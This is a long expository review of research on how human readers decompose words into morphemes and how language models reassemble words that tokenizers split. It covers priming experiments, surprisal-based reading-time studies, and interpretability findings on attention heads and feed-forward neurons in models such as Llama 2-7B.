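Readers seem able to identify a word's parts without first retrieving the whole word. Hasenäcker, Beyersmann and Schroeder (2016), in *Masked Morphological Priming in German-Speaking Adults and Children*, describe how Longtin and Meunier tested this in French with primes that combined real stems and real suffixes into nonexistent words. The prime "sportation" sped up recognition of "sport" as much as the existing word "sportif" did. The effect was the same whether the invented word was easy to interpret, like "rapidifier" (roughly "to rapidify"), or hard, like "sportation". But "rapiduit", whose ending is not a French suffix, did not speed up recognition of "rapide".

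Many researchers regard the "sportation" result as decisive against whole-word access, because nobody has a stored entry for that word. Giraudo and Dal Maso, who defend whole-word access, point instead to a French experiment with prefixes. The invented word "dénom", which has a real prefix, sped up recognition of "nom" (name), but no more than "danom" did, even though "da-" is not a prefix. They conclude that much of the supposed effect of morphemes on early reading comes from shared letters.

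Later experiments with suffixes also found priming when the prime's ending wasn't a suffix. Hasenäcker and colleagues tested 24 adults and 40 children with the German target "Kleid" (dress). The primes were the real word "kleidchen" (little dress), the made-up word "kleidtum" with a real suffix, and the made-up word "kleidekt" with a non-suffix ending. Adults responded faster after all three than after an unrelated word, but the benefit was smaller for "kleidekt". Children also benefited from all three, with no reliable difference between them. In a French study by Beyersmann and others, the most proficient readers gained as much from "tristald", which has a non-suffix ending, as from "tristesse" (sadness) when the target was "triste" (sad). Less proficient readers gained more from primes with a real suffix.

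The clearest example is in English, where Lupker and Spinelli report that "brothic" and "brothap" both speed up recognition of "broth", but "brothel" does not. If readers had to recognise a suffix before they could find "broth", "brothap" should have no effect, because "-ap" is not a suffix.

### Finding the embedded word first

Grainger and Beyersmann (2017) proposed a theory that fits these results without affix stripping. As *Automatic morpheme identification across development* (2022) summarizes it, the reader first identifies a stem as a word embedded at the edge of the letter string. The letters of "corner" activate the entry for "corn", because "corn" is at the left edge, along with the entries for "corner" and "-er".

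The entries for similar words compete, so "corner" inhibits "corn", which would normally cancel the benefit. But "corn" and "-er" together make up the whole word, and Grainger and Beyersmann suggest that this weakens the inhibition. They call this the principle of full decomposition. In "brothel", the letters "el" are left over, so the whole word inhibits "broth" at full strength. "Brothap" has no entry to inhibit "broth", so the benefit remains.

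On this account, readers find "broth" in "brothel" just as they find "corn" in "corner", and the difference between 4 ms and 22 ms arises later. The theory drops suffix stripping but still needs an entry for "-er". Its weak point, as Lupker and Spinelli note, is that Grainger and Beyersmann don't specify how full decomposition would weaken the inhibition. In Taft and Nguyen-Hoan's (2010) more definite rival model, the entry for "-er" itself inhibits the entry for "corner", which leaves "corn" uninhibited for a while.

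Compounds are a good test because they have no affix to strip. Kahraman and Beyersmann (2024), in *Sand, Sandpaper, and Sandwiches*, compared transparent compounds such as "snowball" (target "snow"), opaque ones such as "butterfly" ("butter") and form controls such as "sandwich" ("sand"). In native speakers of English, both types of compound produced more priming than the controls. Full decomposition easily explains this, since "butter" and "fly" account for every letter of "butterfly", while removing "sand" from "sandwich" leaves "wich". A mechanism that detects only affixes would miss the "fly" in "butterfly".

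The control primes were typically five or six times as common as the compounds, and a common word might suppress the word inside it more strongly. Kahraman and Beyersmann included word frequency in their statistical analysis to allow for this.

Children seem to learn to split compounds earlier than suffixed words. Kahraman and Beyersmann cite work in which English-speaking children as young as Year 3 showed priming from "butterfly" to "butter", while other studies found no priming from "corner" to "corn" in children. Recognising "-er" as a suffix takes experience with many words that end in it, but a child who knows "butter" and "fly" can find both in "butterfly". The ages may differ between languages. Hasenäcker and colleagues describe a French study that found priming from falsely suffixed words in children from third grade on.

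### Readers in a second language

When Kahraman and Beyersmann gave the same compounds to Chinese speakers who had learned English later, priming did not differ reliably between "snowball", "butterfly" and "sandwich". They suggest that second-language readers, especially less proficient ones, rely more on shared letters than on morphemes. Heyer and Clahsen had found a similar pattern with suffixes. For learners of English, "hunter", "corner" and "freeze" all sped up recognition of the words inside them, but "freeze" had no such effect for native speakers. Li and Taft found priming in Chinese speakers even from "stranger" to "anger".

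Other experiments found no difference between learners and native speakers. Diependaele and colleagues tested proficient Dutch and Spanish learners of English, and both groups showed the native pattern, with priming from "viewer" and "corner" but not from "freeze". Comesaña, Bertin and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of cognateness of word bases and suffixes on morpho-orthographic processing*, reached the same conclusion with 34 Portuguese speakers. They also found that priming depended on how closely an English stem or suffix resembled its Portuguese translation. But their primes were truly related to their targets, as "storage" is to "store", so the experiment can't show whether these readers would also split "corner".

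Some researchers see a deep difference between first and second languages, and argue that learners depend more on stored words and less on grammatical rules. Others argue that both groups use the same mechanism, and attribute the differences to the influence of the first language or the extra effort of reading in a second one. Grainger and Beyersmann's theory may offer another explanation. If a learner has only a weak entry for "freeze", that entry may not inhibit "free" enough to cancel the priming. Proficient learners should then respond like native speakers, which roughly matches the study results.

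### Whether meaning has an effect from the start

The claim that the first split ignores meaning rests on a failure to find a difference between transparent and opaque pairs. Feldman, Milin and colleagues (2015), in *Must analysis of meaning follow analysis of form?*, object that a single experiment can easily miss a small difference. When they pooled the studies that others had offered as evidence for this claim, transparent pairs produced 10 ms more priming than opaque ones. The 2004 experiment had a 5 ms gap in the same direction.

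Feldman and colleagues also objected to the usual design, in which transparent and opaque primes have different targets. In the experiment by Rastle and colleagues, people responded 23 ms more slowly to the opaque targets even after unrelated primes, so the two priming effects started from different baselines. Feldman's team therefore paired each target with both types of prime. "Sneak" followed either "sneaky", which keeps its meaning, or "sneaker", which mostly doesn't. People responded faster after the prime with the related meaning, whether it was shown for 48 ms or 34 ms. When several prime durations were mixed, the advantage grew steadily with duration.

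*The Role of Semantic Context in Early Morphological Processing* (2017) illustrates how fragile a null result can be. Transparent and opaque pairs did not differ significantly when participants saw only a masked prime, but the test statistic was 3.73 and the threshold for significance was about 3.84. The two types of pair clearly differed when participants also saw a word related in meaning to the target.

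Defenders of an early split by spelling can reply that the transparent prime "sneaky" could activate "sneak" first by its letters and then again through its meaning, quickly enough to affect the response. Diependaele and others have proposed two such processes running in parallel. A prime duration of 34 ms doesn't rule this out, because the response comes about half a second later and the prime's effects can keep developing until then. But if meaning can affect the response however briefly the prime is shown, masked priming can no longer show that spelling comes first.

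Feldman and colleagues think opaque pairs behave more like form controls than like transparent pairs, but this doesn't explain why "corner" primes "corn" more than "brothel" primes "broth". Some network theorists answer that many supposedly opaque pairs, such as "fruitless" and "fruit", are related in meaning. Beyersmann and others replied with an experiment that controlled similarity of meaning more closely and still found priming from opaque pairs.

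Giraudo and Dal Maso reject the idea that a morpheme can act as just a group of letters. They focus instead on its salience, or how prominent it is within a word. A morpheme is more salient if it is frequent, occurs in many words, keeps the same form and meaning, and is hard to confuse with other strings. In their view, a suffix stands out because readers know many whole words that contain it. Their evidence includes the finding that "coolant" primes "cool" more strongly than "rampant" primes "ramp", although both primes end in "-ant". Unlike a simple stripping rule, this account predicts differences of degree between suffixes. It explains "sportation" less well, because in their theory a new word need not have any connection to morpheme units.

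### A more sensitive version of the test

Lupker and Spinelli first repeated the 2004 experiment with twice as many participants, using 36 of its targets of each type. They then added a brief extra prime before the usual one. In one version the extra prime was the target itself, so participants saw "walk" for 33 ms, then "walker", then "WALK". In another it was only the ending, so "er" came before "walker". Researchers call the technique sandwich priming, and it usually makes priming effects larger. The table gives the effects in milliseconds.

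| Pair | Usual prime only | Target shown first | Ending shown first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transparent (walker, walk) | 27 | 45 | 42 |
| Opaque (corner, corn) | 27 | 23 | 13 |
| Form control (brothel, broth) | 11 | 5 | 8 |

Only the transparent effect grew significantly. This is hard to reconcile with network theories that attribute the 27 ms effect in the opaque condition to a hidden similarity of meaning. If "corner" and "corn" were related enough to produce the same effect as "walker" and "walk" in the ordinary test, the extra prime should have increased both effects. These theories also don't easily explain the benefit from showing "er" first, because "er" has nothing in common with "walk" in spelling or meaning. That benefit suggests that readers have some separate representation of the suffix.

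Theories of decomposition also predicted that both effects would grow. Grainger and Beyersmann's theory can explain why transparent priming increased, since the entry for the meaning of "walk" could strengthen the entry for its form, but it can't explain why opaque priming didn't change. Lupker and Spinelli suggest that speed depends on how well the active entries fit together as well as on how active they are. The entries for "walk", "-er" and "walker" support one another, but those for "corn", "-er" and "corner" conflict, and activating one of them further doesn't resolve the conflict.

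After these experiments, an early split that ignores meaning completely looks less likely than it did in 2004. The evidence that a suffix-like ending matters even in a false split has held up better. Opaque pairs produced more priming than form controls in the ordinary replication and in the version with the target shown first, but the difference was not reliable in the smaller experiment with the ending shown first.

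### How tokenizers differ

Like the proposed early stage of reading, a tokenizer splits words by form, without using meaning. But it cuts the same string the same way whatever the sentence is about, and it finishes before the model receives any text, so the model receives words already split, while a reader would have to find the split.

Readers can also consider several analyses of a word at once. In Grainger and Beyersmann's theory, "corner" activates "corn", "-er" and "corner" together, and the reader settles on whichever entries fit. A tokenizer gives the model only one analysis. If "corner" is a single token, the embedding of "corn" contributes nothing to its initial vector, so the model has no false split to reject. But if "walker" and "walk" are both single tokens, the model has to learn from their use that they are related. When a tokenizer cuts "unhappiness" into un|h|appiness, the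 input doesn't show that the word contains "happy" and "-ness".

Readers appear to treat "corner" and "brothel" differently because "corner" divides completely into known parts, "corn" and "-er", while "brothel" leaves "el" over after "broth". Byte-pair encoding doesn't make this distinction. Its vocabulary includes single characters as well as longer strings, so its tokens cover every letter of both words. It could produce broth|el or corn|er, depending on the frequency counts. Full coverage therefore doesn't indicate whether a split makes sense.

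Tokenizers also split mainly rare words, whether or not they have several morphemes. Readers in the priming experiments seem to split fairly common words too, such as "corner", at least briefly.

### Predicting reading times from tokens and morphemes

The mismatch has a practical consequence for psycholinguists who use language models to predict how long people spend on each word. The usual measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability in its context, which is higher for less expected words. A model that splits a word gives a probability to each token, so researchers add up the surprisals:

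$$-\log P(s_1 s_2 s_3 \mid c) = -\log P(s_1 \mid c) - \log P(s_2 \mid c, s_1) - \log P(s_3 \mid c, s_1, s_2)$$

Here $c$ is the preceding text and $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ are the tokens of one word. If their probabilities are 1/64, 1/4 and 1/2, their surprisals are 6, 2 and 1 bits, which add up to 9 bits for the word.

Nair and Resnik (2023), in *Words, Subwords, and Morphemes*, asked whether it matters that these tokens are not morphemes. Psycholinguists often use GPT-2, whose tokenizer splits "decomposition" into dec|om|position, while research on human readers would suggest parts like "de", "compose" and "-ition". Nair and Resnik trained three 5-gram models on the same corpus of American English. These simple models estimate the probability of each unit from the four before it. One predicted whole words, one predicted GPT-2 tokens, and one predicted morphemes identified by a separate program.

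Nair and Resnik then compared the models' surprisals with two sets of reading times, one from eye-tracking ten people as they read newspaper articles and the other from 181 people reading stories one word at a time at their own pace. For each model, they measured how much surprisal improved a statistical prediction of reading time that already used word length and frequency. On the newspaper data, the improvement in log likelihood per word was 0.01 for all three models. On the stories, it was 0.009 for whole words, 0.01 for tokens and 0.008 for morphemes, and the differences were not significant.

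That result is only limited evidence that tokens are good enough, because most of the words in the test were whole tokens. The GPT-2 tokenizer split only 5% of them, compared with 25% for the morpheme program. When Nair and Resnik analysed split and unsplit words separately, the token model was significantly worse at predicting reading times for the words it split. The morpheme model showed no such drop.

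When words were divided into morphemes, surprisal rose with each additional part, as one would expect if each part takes some effort to process. When they were divided into tokens, surprisal jumped from unsplit to split words but was about the same for words of two, three and four tokens. Nair and Resnik conclude that surprisal from morphemes models human reading more realistically. However, part of the jump may reflect word frequency, because a tokenizer splits mainly rare words, which are surprising however one divides them. For the same reason, the words that the tokenizer splits differ from those that the morpheme program splits and are probably harder.

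The use of 5-gram models limits what these results imply for current language models. When a 5-gram model predicts the third token of a word, it can use only two tokens from before the word, so each split reduces its context. Nair and Resnik considered their corpus too small to retrain a GPT-style transformer, which could use all of the word's fragments and much more of the preceding text. Awkward splits might do less harm in a transformer if attention can combine the fragments.

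## How attention carries fragments to the end of the word

Before a transformer can assemble a split word, attention has to bring information from the earlier fragments to the last one. Busigin and Pinter traced this transfer in Llama 2-7B, which has 32 layers, and then compared it with eleven other models. They artificially split words that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary.

### Pairs of words that share a fragment

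Canonicity is the similarity between a split word's vector and the intact word's. Busigin and Pinter measured it at Layer 30, the second-to-last layer, because the final layer reshapes the vector to predict the next token. Canonicity also tracked the model's predictions. The model's top prediction for the next token matched its prediction after the intact word 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and 24% of the time in the lowest fifth.

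The word "advanced" shows what a low score means. When it is split as ad|vanced, the model predicts continuations such as "technology", much as it does after the intact word. When it is split as advance|d, the model predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". A linguist would prefer the second split because it keeps the verb whole, so a cut near a morpheme boundary isn't necessarily easier for the model.

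Busigin and Pinter used a pool of 8,933 words to build pairs of splits that share one fragment but differ in canonicity by at least 0.30. The splits share the last fragment in 6,409 pairs, such as po|or (canonicity 0.91) and err|or (0.48), and the first fragment in another 6,254, such as fo|lder (0.94) and fo|od (0.51).

Each type of pair isolates one part of the process. In po|or and err|or, the last position starts with the embedding of "or" in both runs, so any later difference there must come through attention from "po" or "err". In fo|lder and fo|od, the vectors at "fo" are identical at every layer, because later fragments cannot affect earlier positions. The same information from "fo" is therefore available to attention in both runs, and the difference between success and failure should come from how the model processes the last fragment.

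The second argument has a gap. Because the last fragment helps determine the attention weights, attention could still copy different amounts from "fo" in the two runs. But Busigin and Pinter found that the attention outputs at Layer 1 were nearly the same within such pairs, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.74 for words with different first fragments.

### The transfer at Layer 1

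To find where the first fragment's information arrives, Busigin and Pinter used activation patching. They ran the model on err|or, replaced the attention output of one layer at "or" with the output from po|or, and let the model finish. They then measured how similar the Layer 30 vector was to that of the intact word "poor". With $c$ for this similarity, the score is

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}} - c_{\text{failed}}}$$

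The average similarity was 0.44 without a patch and 0.91 for the successful split. Patching the attention output of Layer 1, the model's second layer, raised it to 0.69. This closed 53% of the gap, more than patching any other single component did. Patching the attention output of Layer 0 had no effect.

The patch also raised the share of cases in which the model's top next token matched its prediction after the intact source word ("poor" in this example), from 3.5% to 27.6%. For the successful splits, the share was 60.4%. A patch from an unrelated word closed only 8% of the gap in similarity, so the improvement depended on which word supplied the attention output.

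Attention also links neighbouring words in ordinary text, so Busigin and Pinter repeated the experiment on 1,000 two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat". Because these sequences have no intact version, Busigin and Pinter compared the patched vector with the one from the source run instead. On this measure, the patch closed 6.2% of the gap for ordinary sequences and 50.8% for split words. Layer 1 therefore contributes about eight times as much when the two tokens belong to one word. Names and fixed phrases such as "hot dog" would be a useful intermediate case, since their meaning also depends on combining the parts.

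In pairs that share the first fragment, patching the same attention output closed only 1% of the gap. In the reverse direction, patching the failed split's attention output into the successful split lowered its score only from 0.94 to 0.92. The information that attention carries from "fo" is therefore interchangeable between "folder" and "food", and the feed-forward layer determines whether the model assembles the word.

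### What the heads copy

Three of the 32 heads in Layer 1 account for most of the attention effect. When Busigin and Pinter patched head 27 alone, they closed 17% of the gap, and patching heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%. Patching all three closed 39%, more than the 24% sum of the separate results. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so the extra effect must arise in later steps, where the computation is not a simple sum.

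Busigin and Pinter separately patched the heads' attention weights and their values (the vectors they copy). Patching the values at the first fragment produced almost the whole effect, while patching the attention weights changed very little. So the heads already give the first fragment a suitable weight in the failed run, and the two runs differ in what the heads copy from it.

The weights could still be essential, because patching detects only what differs between two runs and would miss a pattern of attention that both words need. Ferrando and Voita (2024) object more generally in *Information Flow Routes* that the results of patching depend on the contrasting input the experimenter chooses.

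The three heads push the vector at the last fragment slightly towards the embedding of the whole word. The cosine similarity between their outputs and that embedding averages 0.053, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. This alignment is very weak, though two random directions in the model's 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of only about 0.016, positive or negative. The alignment is also consistent across words, and splits with a stronger push tend to have higher canonicity (a rank correlation of 0.52).

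This push can't be a finished representation of the word. For pairs of words that share their first fragment, head 27's outputs have an average similarity of 0.998, so it writes practically the same vector for "folder" and "food". At most, that vector can favour something the embeddings of both words have in common. The model still has to combine it with "lder" or "od" to tell the two words apart.

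### Longer words

Busigin and Pinter next split single-token words into as many as six fragments. They chose pairs of words that differ only in the first fragment, such as ant|ic|ipa|tion and part|ic|ipa|tion, because information from that fragment has the furthest to travel to reach the last one. This time they patched the complete residual-stream vector at the last fragment, one layer at a time, and looked for the first layer at which the patch closed 80% of the gap.

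Llama 2-7B reached 80% at Layer 2 for words of two fragments, Layer 5 for three and four, and Layer 6 for six. The third fragment adds about three layers, and each later fragment adds less than one on average. Distance to the end of the word also matters. When three-fragment words differed only in the middle fragment, the model reached 80% at Layer 3 instead of Layer 5.

The delay arises partly because some of the information travels in steps. In part|ic|ipa|tion, the position of "tion" can get information about "part" directly, or through "ic" and "ipa" after those positions have picked it up. To test for such relays, Busigin and Pinter ran the model on the successful word and replaced the vector at a middle fragment with the one from the failed word. The two words have the same middle fragments, so any damage must come from what those positions had already gathered from the first fragment.

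Each middle fragment mattered mainly during a window of two or three layers. Replacing the vector at the second fragment did the most damage at Layer 2, and the window shifted about one layer deeper with each later fragment. The timing for a given position was the same in words of three, four and five fragments, which is consistent with information moving along the word from left to right.

No single relay is critical. When Busigin and Pinter replaced all the middle vectors together, canonicity at the last fragment fell by at most 9% in three-fragment words and 21% in five-fragment words. In the longer words, this loss was 1.6 times the sum of the losses from replacing the fragments one at a time, so the relays are partly redundant. This redundancy may explain why additional fragments require so little extra depth.

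The 21% probably underestimates what the relays contribute. Even failed splits such as err|or have a canonicity of about 0.5, so the score cannot fall far. The experiment also replaced the vectors at one layer at a time, so the middle positions could read from the intact first fragment again in later layers.

### Positional encoding and depth

Attention needs position information to pick out the token immediately before the current one, and models represent position in different ways. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position in the text and adds it to the embedding of the token there. Rotary encoding (RoPE), which Llama 2 uses, rotates the vectors that a head compares. The angle of rotation grows with position, so the match between two tokens depends on the distance between them. ALiBi lowers the match in proportion to distance.

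Busigin and Pinter repeated their experiments on twelve models from eight families. In all of them, attention first brought in information from the earlier fragment, and then a feed-forward layer combined it with the last fragment. But the models differed in how many layers this took. The table gives the first layer at which patching the vector at the last fragment closed 80% of the gap.

| Model | Positional encoding | Layers in model | Two fragments | Four fragments |
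| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J-6B | rotary | 28 | 1 | 5 |
| Llama 2-7B | rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemma 2-2B | rotary | 26 | 2 | 5 |
| Pythia-410M | rotary | 24 | 3 | 6 |
| Pythia-1B | rotary | 16 | 3 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | rotary | 32 | 3 | 6 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | learned | 24 | 5 | 11 |
| OPT-1.3B | learned | 24 | 7 | 11 |
| GPT-2 Large | learned | 36 | 7 | 15 |
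| GPT-2 XL | learned | 48 | 7 | 17 |
| OPT-6.7B | learned | 32 | 10 | 14 |

Busigin and Pinter put the range at 1 to 5 layers for models with rotary encoding and 5 to 10 for those with learned positions. For two fragments, the rotary models in the table finish by Layer 3. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since Pythia-410M finishes earlier than OPT-6.7B, which has about sixteen times as many parameters. The tokenizer and training text don't explain it either. GPT-J-6B and GPT-Neo-1.3B share both, but patching the vector after Layer 1 closes 83% of the gap in GPT-J-6B and 4% in GPT-Neo-1.3B.

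The division is clear only if we count layers from the bottom. The two groups overlap if we measure depth as a share of the whole network, because Pythia-1B needs Layer 3 of 16 (19%) and GPT-2 XL needs Layer 7 of 48 (15%). The twelve models are also not independent, because three are versions of Pythia, two are from the GPT-2 family, and two are from the OPT family. Training two models that differ only in positional encoding would be a stronger test.

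Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head that has relative positions can attend sharply to the previous fragment and copy from it in one step. A model with learned positions would first have to compute from two absolute positions that the tokens are adjacent, which would spread the process over several layers. This explanation fits the twelve models, but Busigin and Pinter have not tested it.

The first half has some independent support. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) proved in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* that a head with rotary encoding can put almost all its attention on the previous token, whatever the tokens are. Rotary encoding divides each vector into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair at its own speed, the fastest by one radian per token. Suppose every token supplies the same vector for comparison, and the current position compares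 it with a copy turned back by one step. For the fastest pair, the match is 1 at the previous token, cos 1 ≈ 0.54 at the tokens on either side, and cos 2 ≈ −0.42 one token further away.

This pair would match almost perfectly again seven tokens back (cos 6 ≈ 0.96), but the slower pairs don't line up there. Making the vectors longer then concentrates the attention as sharply as one likes. Barbero and colleagues found a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token in much this way. They also proved that a head with no positional encoding can't do this. But their proof doesn't cover learned positions, so it doesn't show that GPT-2 needs extra layers.

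### Which fragments attract each other in GPT-2

GPT-2's first layer already favours both nearby tokens and tokens that belong together. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, showed this from the weights of the smallest version of the model, mostly without running any text through it. In the first layer, the input at each position is just the embedding of the token, $e$, plus the vector for its position, $p$. The score that determines how much position $i$ attends to position $j$ is therefore

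$$s_{i,j} = \frac{(e_i + p_i)\,W\,(e_j + p_j)^{\top}}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b\,(e_j + p_j)^{\top}}{\sigma_j}$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are learned weights of the head, and $\sigma$ is a scaling factor. Multiplying out the brackets gives six terms. The term containing $e_i W e_j^{\top}$ depends on which two tokens are involved and hardly at all on their positions.

Kamoda and colleagues fixed the current token and used this term to rank all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. For the fragment "iens", head 7 ranked "sap" first and "Al" second, which give "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "tarian", head 4 ranked "Liber" first. Head 7 also paired the name "Jackson" with "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael".

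To test this more widely, they checked whether each head's highest-ranked tokens were the ones that most often precede the current token in a large collection of web text. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, head 7 scored 0.88 and the other eleven heads scored between 0.29 and 0.81. Some of those eleven favour different tokens. Head 1, for instance, favours earlier copies of the current token.

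The terms that depend only on position favour nearby tokens. One rises steadily towards the current position and another rises and falls in waves, but after the model converts the scores into attention weights, most of the weight falls on the nearest tokens. When Kamoda and colleagues ran real text through the model, the attention of head 7 followed this prediction.

This does not necessarily contradict the twelve-model comparison, in which the first two layers of GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL accomplish almost nothing. Those models are much larger than the one Kamoda and colleagues analysed. The scores also measure only where a head attends, not what it copies or whether later layers can use it, so GPT-2 might find the right fragment at once and still need several more layers to build the word.

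A token that is already a whole word doesn't need to combine with its neighbour, so the model should attend to close tokens selectively. Kamoda and colleagues also did not find what in the weights switches this attention off for whole words.

### Words that always span several tokens

The main limit of the patching study is that Busigin and Pinter had to exclude every word the tokenizer always splits, since canonicity requires an intact version. These include many rare words, technical terms and names, for which reassembly probably matters most. The tested words were also split in ways the model rarely receives. It normally receives "poor" as one token rather than as po|or, whereas it receives un|h|appiness in the same three pieces every time. The experiments also presented each word outside a sentence.

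Kaplan and colleagues studied 5,571 naturally split two-token words in their original context in Wikipedia articles. They measured how much the last fragment attended to the first in each layer of Llama 2-7B and, for comparison, how much single-token words attended to the token before them. Split words had higher attention weights at Layers 1 and 2, counting from zero, and lower weights from Layer 3 to Layer 17. Their attention to the first fragment fell by as much as 90% after the early peak. Words of three and four tokens followed the same trend.

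The timing agrees well with the patching results, including at Layer 0, where attention to the preceding token was slightly weaker for split words than for whole words. But a large attention weight doesn't guarantee a large effect, because the vector the head copies may be small or irrelevant.

Ferrando and Voita avoided this problem by estimating how much each copied vector contributed to the result. They analysed Llama 2-7B on 1,000 ordinary sentences and found two relevant kinds of head. Previous-token heads draw mostly on the token immediately before, whatever it is. Subword merging heads draw mostly on earlier fragments of the same word. In Llama 2-7B they are in the lower layers, where they are among the most important heads. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (Correia, Niculae and Martins, 2019) had earlier reported subword merging heads in a translation model.

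Ferrando and Voita also require a merging head to contribute almost nothing at the first token of a word in at least 70% of cases. Llama 2-7B therefore has heads that are active mainly when there is something to merge, although this doesn't explain how the weights produce that behaviour. The two kinds of head could also provide the two routes in longer words, with previous-token heads passing information from one fragment to the next and merging heads reading from further back.

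Once the earlier fragments have reached the end of the word, their separate identities seem to fade. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes to identify the preceding tokens from a single vector in Llama 2-7B. For Wikipedia words that the tokenizer splits, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply within the early layers at the last fragment, but not at other tokens. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites the fragments as it forms the word. However, the information may still be there in a form that a linear probe can't read.

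## How feed-forward layers turn fragments into a word

Once attention has copied information about "fo" to the position of "lder", the vector there is roughly the sum of the model's information about each fragment. The model still has to turn that sum into a vector for "folder". In the patching experiments, whether this worked depended on the feed-forward layer. Researchers have linked these layers to word assembly since 2022, when they found single neurons that appeared to respond to whole words.

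### Neurons that respond to whole words

Elhage and colleagues described neurons in early layers that fire on the last token of a multi-token word. One fires on "ing" when the token before it is "Trend", so it responds to "Trending" rather than to the ending alone. Three other neurons respond to the token "die", one each in German, Dutch and Afrikaans text. They concluded that early layers often convert the tokenizer's artificial units into more meaningful ones.

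They found these neurons in models they had altered for the purpose. In ordinary models, they had made almost no progress in understanding the early feed-forward layers, because many neurons are polysemantic: they respond to several unrelated things. The altered models used a different nonlinear function, in which large values suppress small ones. For example, the values 4, 1, 4, 1 become roughly 2, 0, 2, 0. This encourages the model to represent a concept with one strongly active neuron instead of many weakly active ones.

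To check whether the change helped, some of the researchers inspected 600 neurons, half from altered models and half from ordinary ones, without knowing which kind of model each neuron came from. For each neuron, they usually read about 20 passages in which it fired strongly, with the relevant tokens highlighted. They had one or two minutes to find a single rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. In models of up to 40 layers, they found such a rule for about 60% of the neurons from altered models and 35% of those from ordinary ones. In the 64-layer model, the gap was smaller, at 42% to 33%.

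Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about this test. A neuron might fire strongly on "Trending" and more weakly on fifty unrelated words, and an inspector who sees only the strongest cases would miss all fifty. The inspectors also didn't look for cases where the supposed pattern occurred but the neuron didn't fire.

### Many neurons for one phrase

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for similar neurons in seven ordinary models from the Pythia family. They chose 21 compounds, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose two words mean something different together than apart. The tokenizer gives each word its own token, so the model has to combine the two words much as it combines fragments of a single word.

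Their method, sparse probing, trains a linear probe that may use at most $k$ neurons. For "social security", the probe has to separate that phrase from "social" followed by other words and from "security" preceded by other words. The method keeps the neurons whose average activity differs most between the two groups, then searches for the best set of $k$. With $k = 1$, it finds the most informative neuron. A small $k$ also prevents the probe from combining thousands of weak correlations into a detector of its own.

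Many single neurons distinguished their compound from these near misses almost perfectly. But when Gurnee and colleagues ran the same neurons on much more text, the neurons also fired for a huge variety of other phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responds to "factors" after "prime" and to "Coven" after "International". In a sample of ten billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest firings were on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". That is exactly 80%, so someone applying the earlier rule could have classified it as a detector for those German words.

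A single polysemantic neuron can't identify a phrase, but a group of them can. Suppose five neurons each output 0 or 1, and two phrases both activate one of the neurons.

| Phrase | A | B | C | D | E | A + B + C | A + D + E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| social security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| prime factors | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Neuron A fires for both, so it doesn't distinguish them, but the sums do. Gurnee and colleagues found this in a real model. Three neurons in one layer fired for "social security" and for many other inputs, some of which activated a single neuron more strongly than the phrase did. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination the researchers observed.

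Representing more things than there are neurons in this way is called superposition. For example, 2,000 neurons can form more than 600,000 groups of three in which no two groups share more than one neuron. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, but the smallest Pythia model has about 12,000 neurons, too few for each pair to have its own.

Token sequences suit this scheme because only one pair of tokens can end at a given position. If several phrases could end there, their neurons would fire together, and an absent phrase might seem present because it shared neurons with them.

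Gurnee and colleagues also worked out that such neurons should have large input weights and strongly negative biases (constants added before the nonlinear function), so that they stay inactive unless several inputs activate them together. In all the models, this pattern was much clearer in the early layers than in later ones.

It is less clear how these neurons change as models grow. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that larger models have more neurons specialised for particular two- and three-token sequences, and that each layer mostly covers sequences that earlier layers don't. Gurnee and colleagues expected a similar trend, but the number of neurons their probes needed to detect compounds hardly depended on model size.

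Even with this overlap, not every neuron matters for every input. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 200 neurons reproduced almost all of Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour on a subject-verb agreement task. The task wasn't word assembly, but the result suggests that researchers can still trace a computation through polysemantic neurons.

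### Whether a single step is enough

The simplest way for a neuron to recognise "poor" from po|or is to act as an AND gate, which is active only if both inputs are present. With the common nonlinear function ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, such a neuron computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{po} + \text{or} - 1)$$

where each fragment counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. With both fragments the result is 1, and with only one it is 0.

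The trouble starts when the neuron also has to respond to other words. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind explained this with the names of athletes. Suppose a neuron adds a weight for the first name to a weight for the surname and fires if the total exceeds a threshold $\theta$. If it fires for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, then

$$w_{\text{Michael}} + w_{\text{Jordan}} > \theta \quad \text{and} \quad w_{\text{Tim}} + w_{\text{Duncan}} > \theta$$

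The four weights add up to more than $2\theta$, and this sum also equals the total for Michael Duncan plus the total for Tim Jordan. At least one of those two names must therefore exceed the threshold too. A group of neurons that each respond to different sets of names can correct such errors, because the false alarms differ from neuron to neuron while their responses to the correct name add up.

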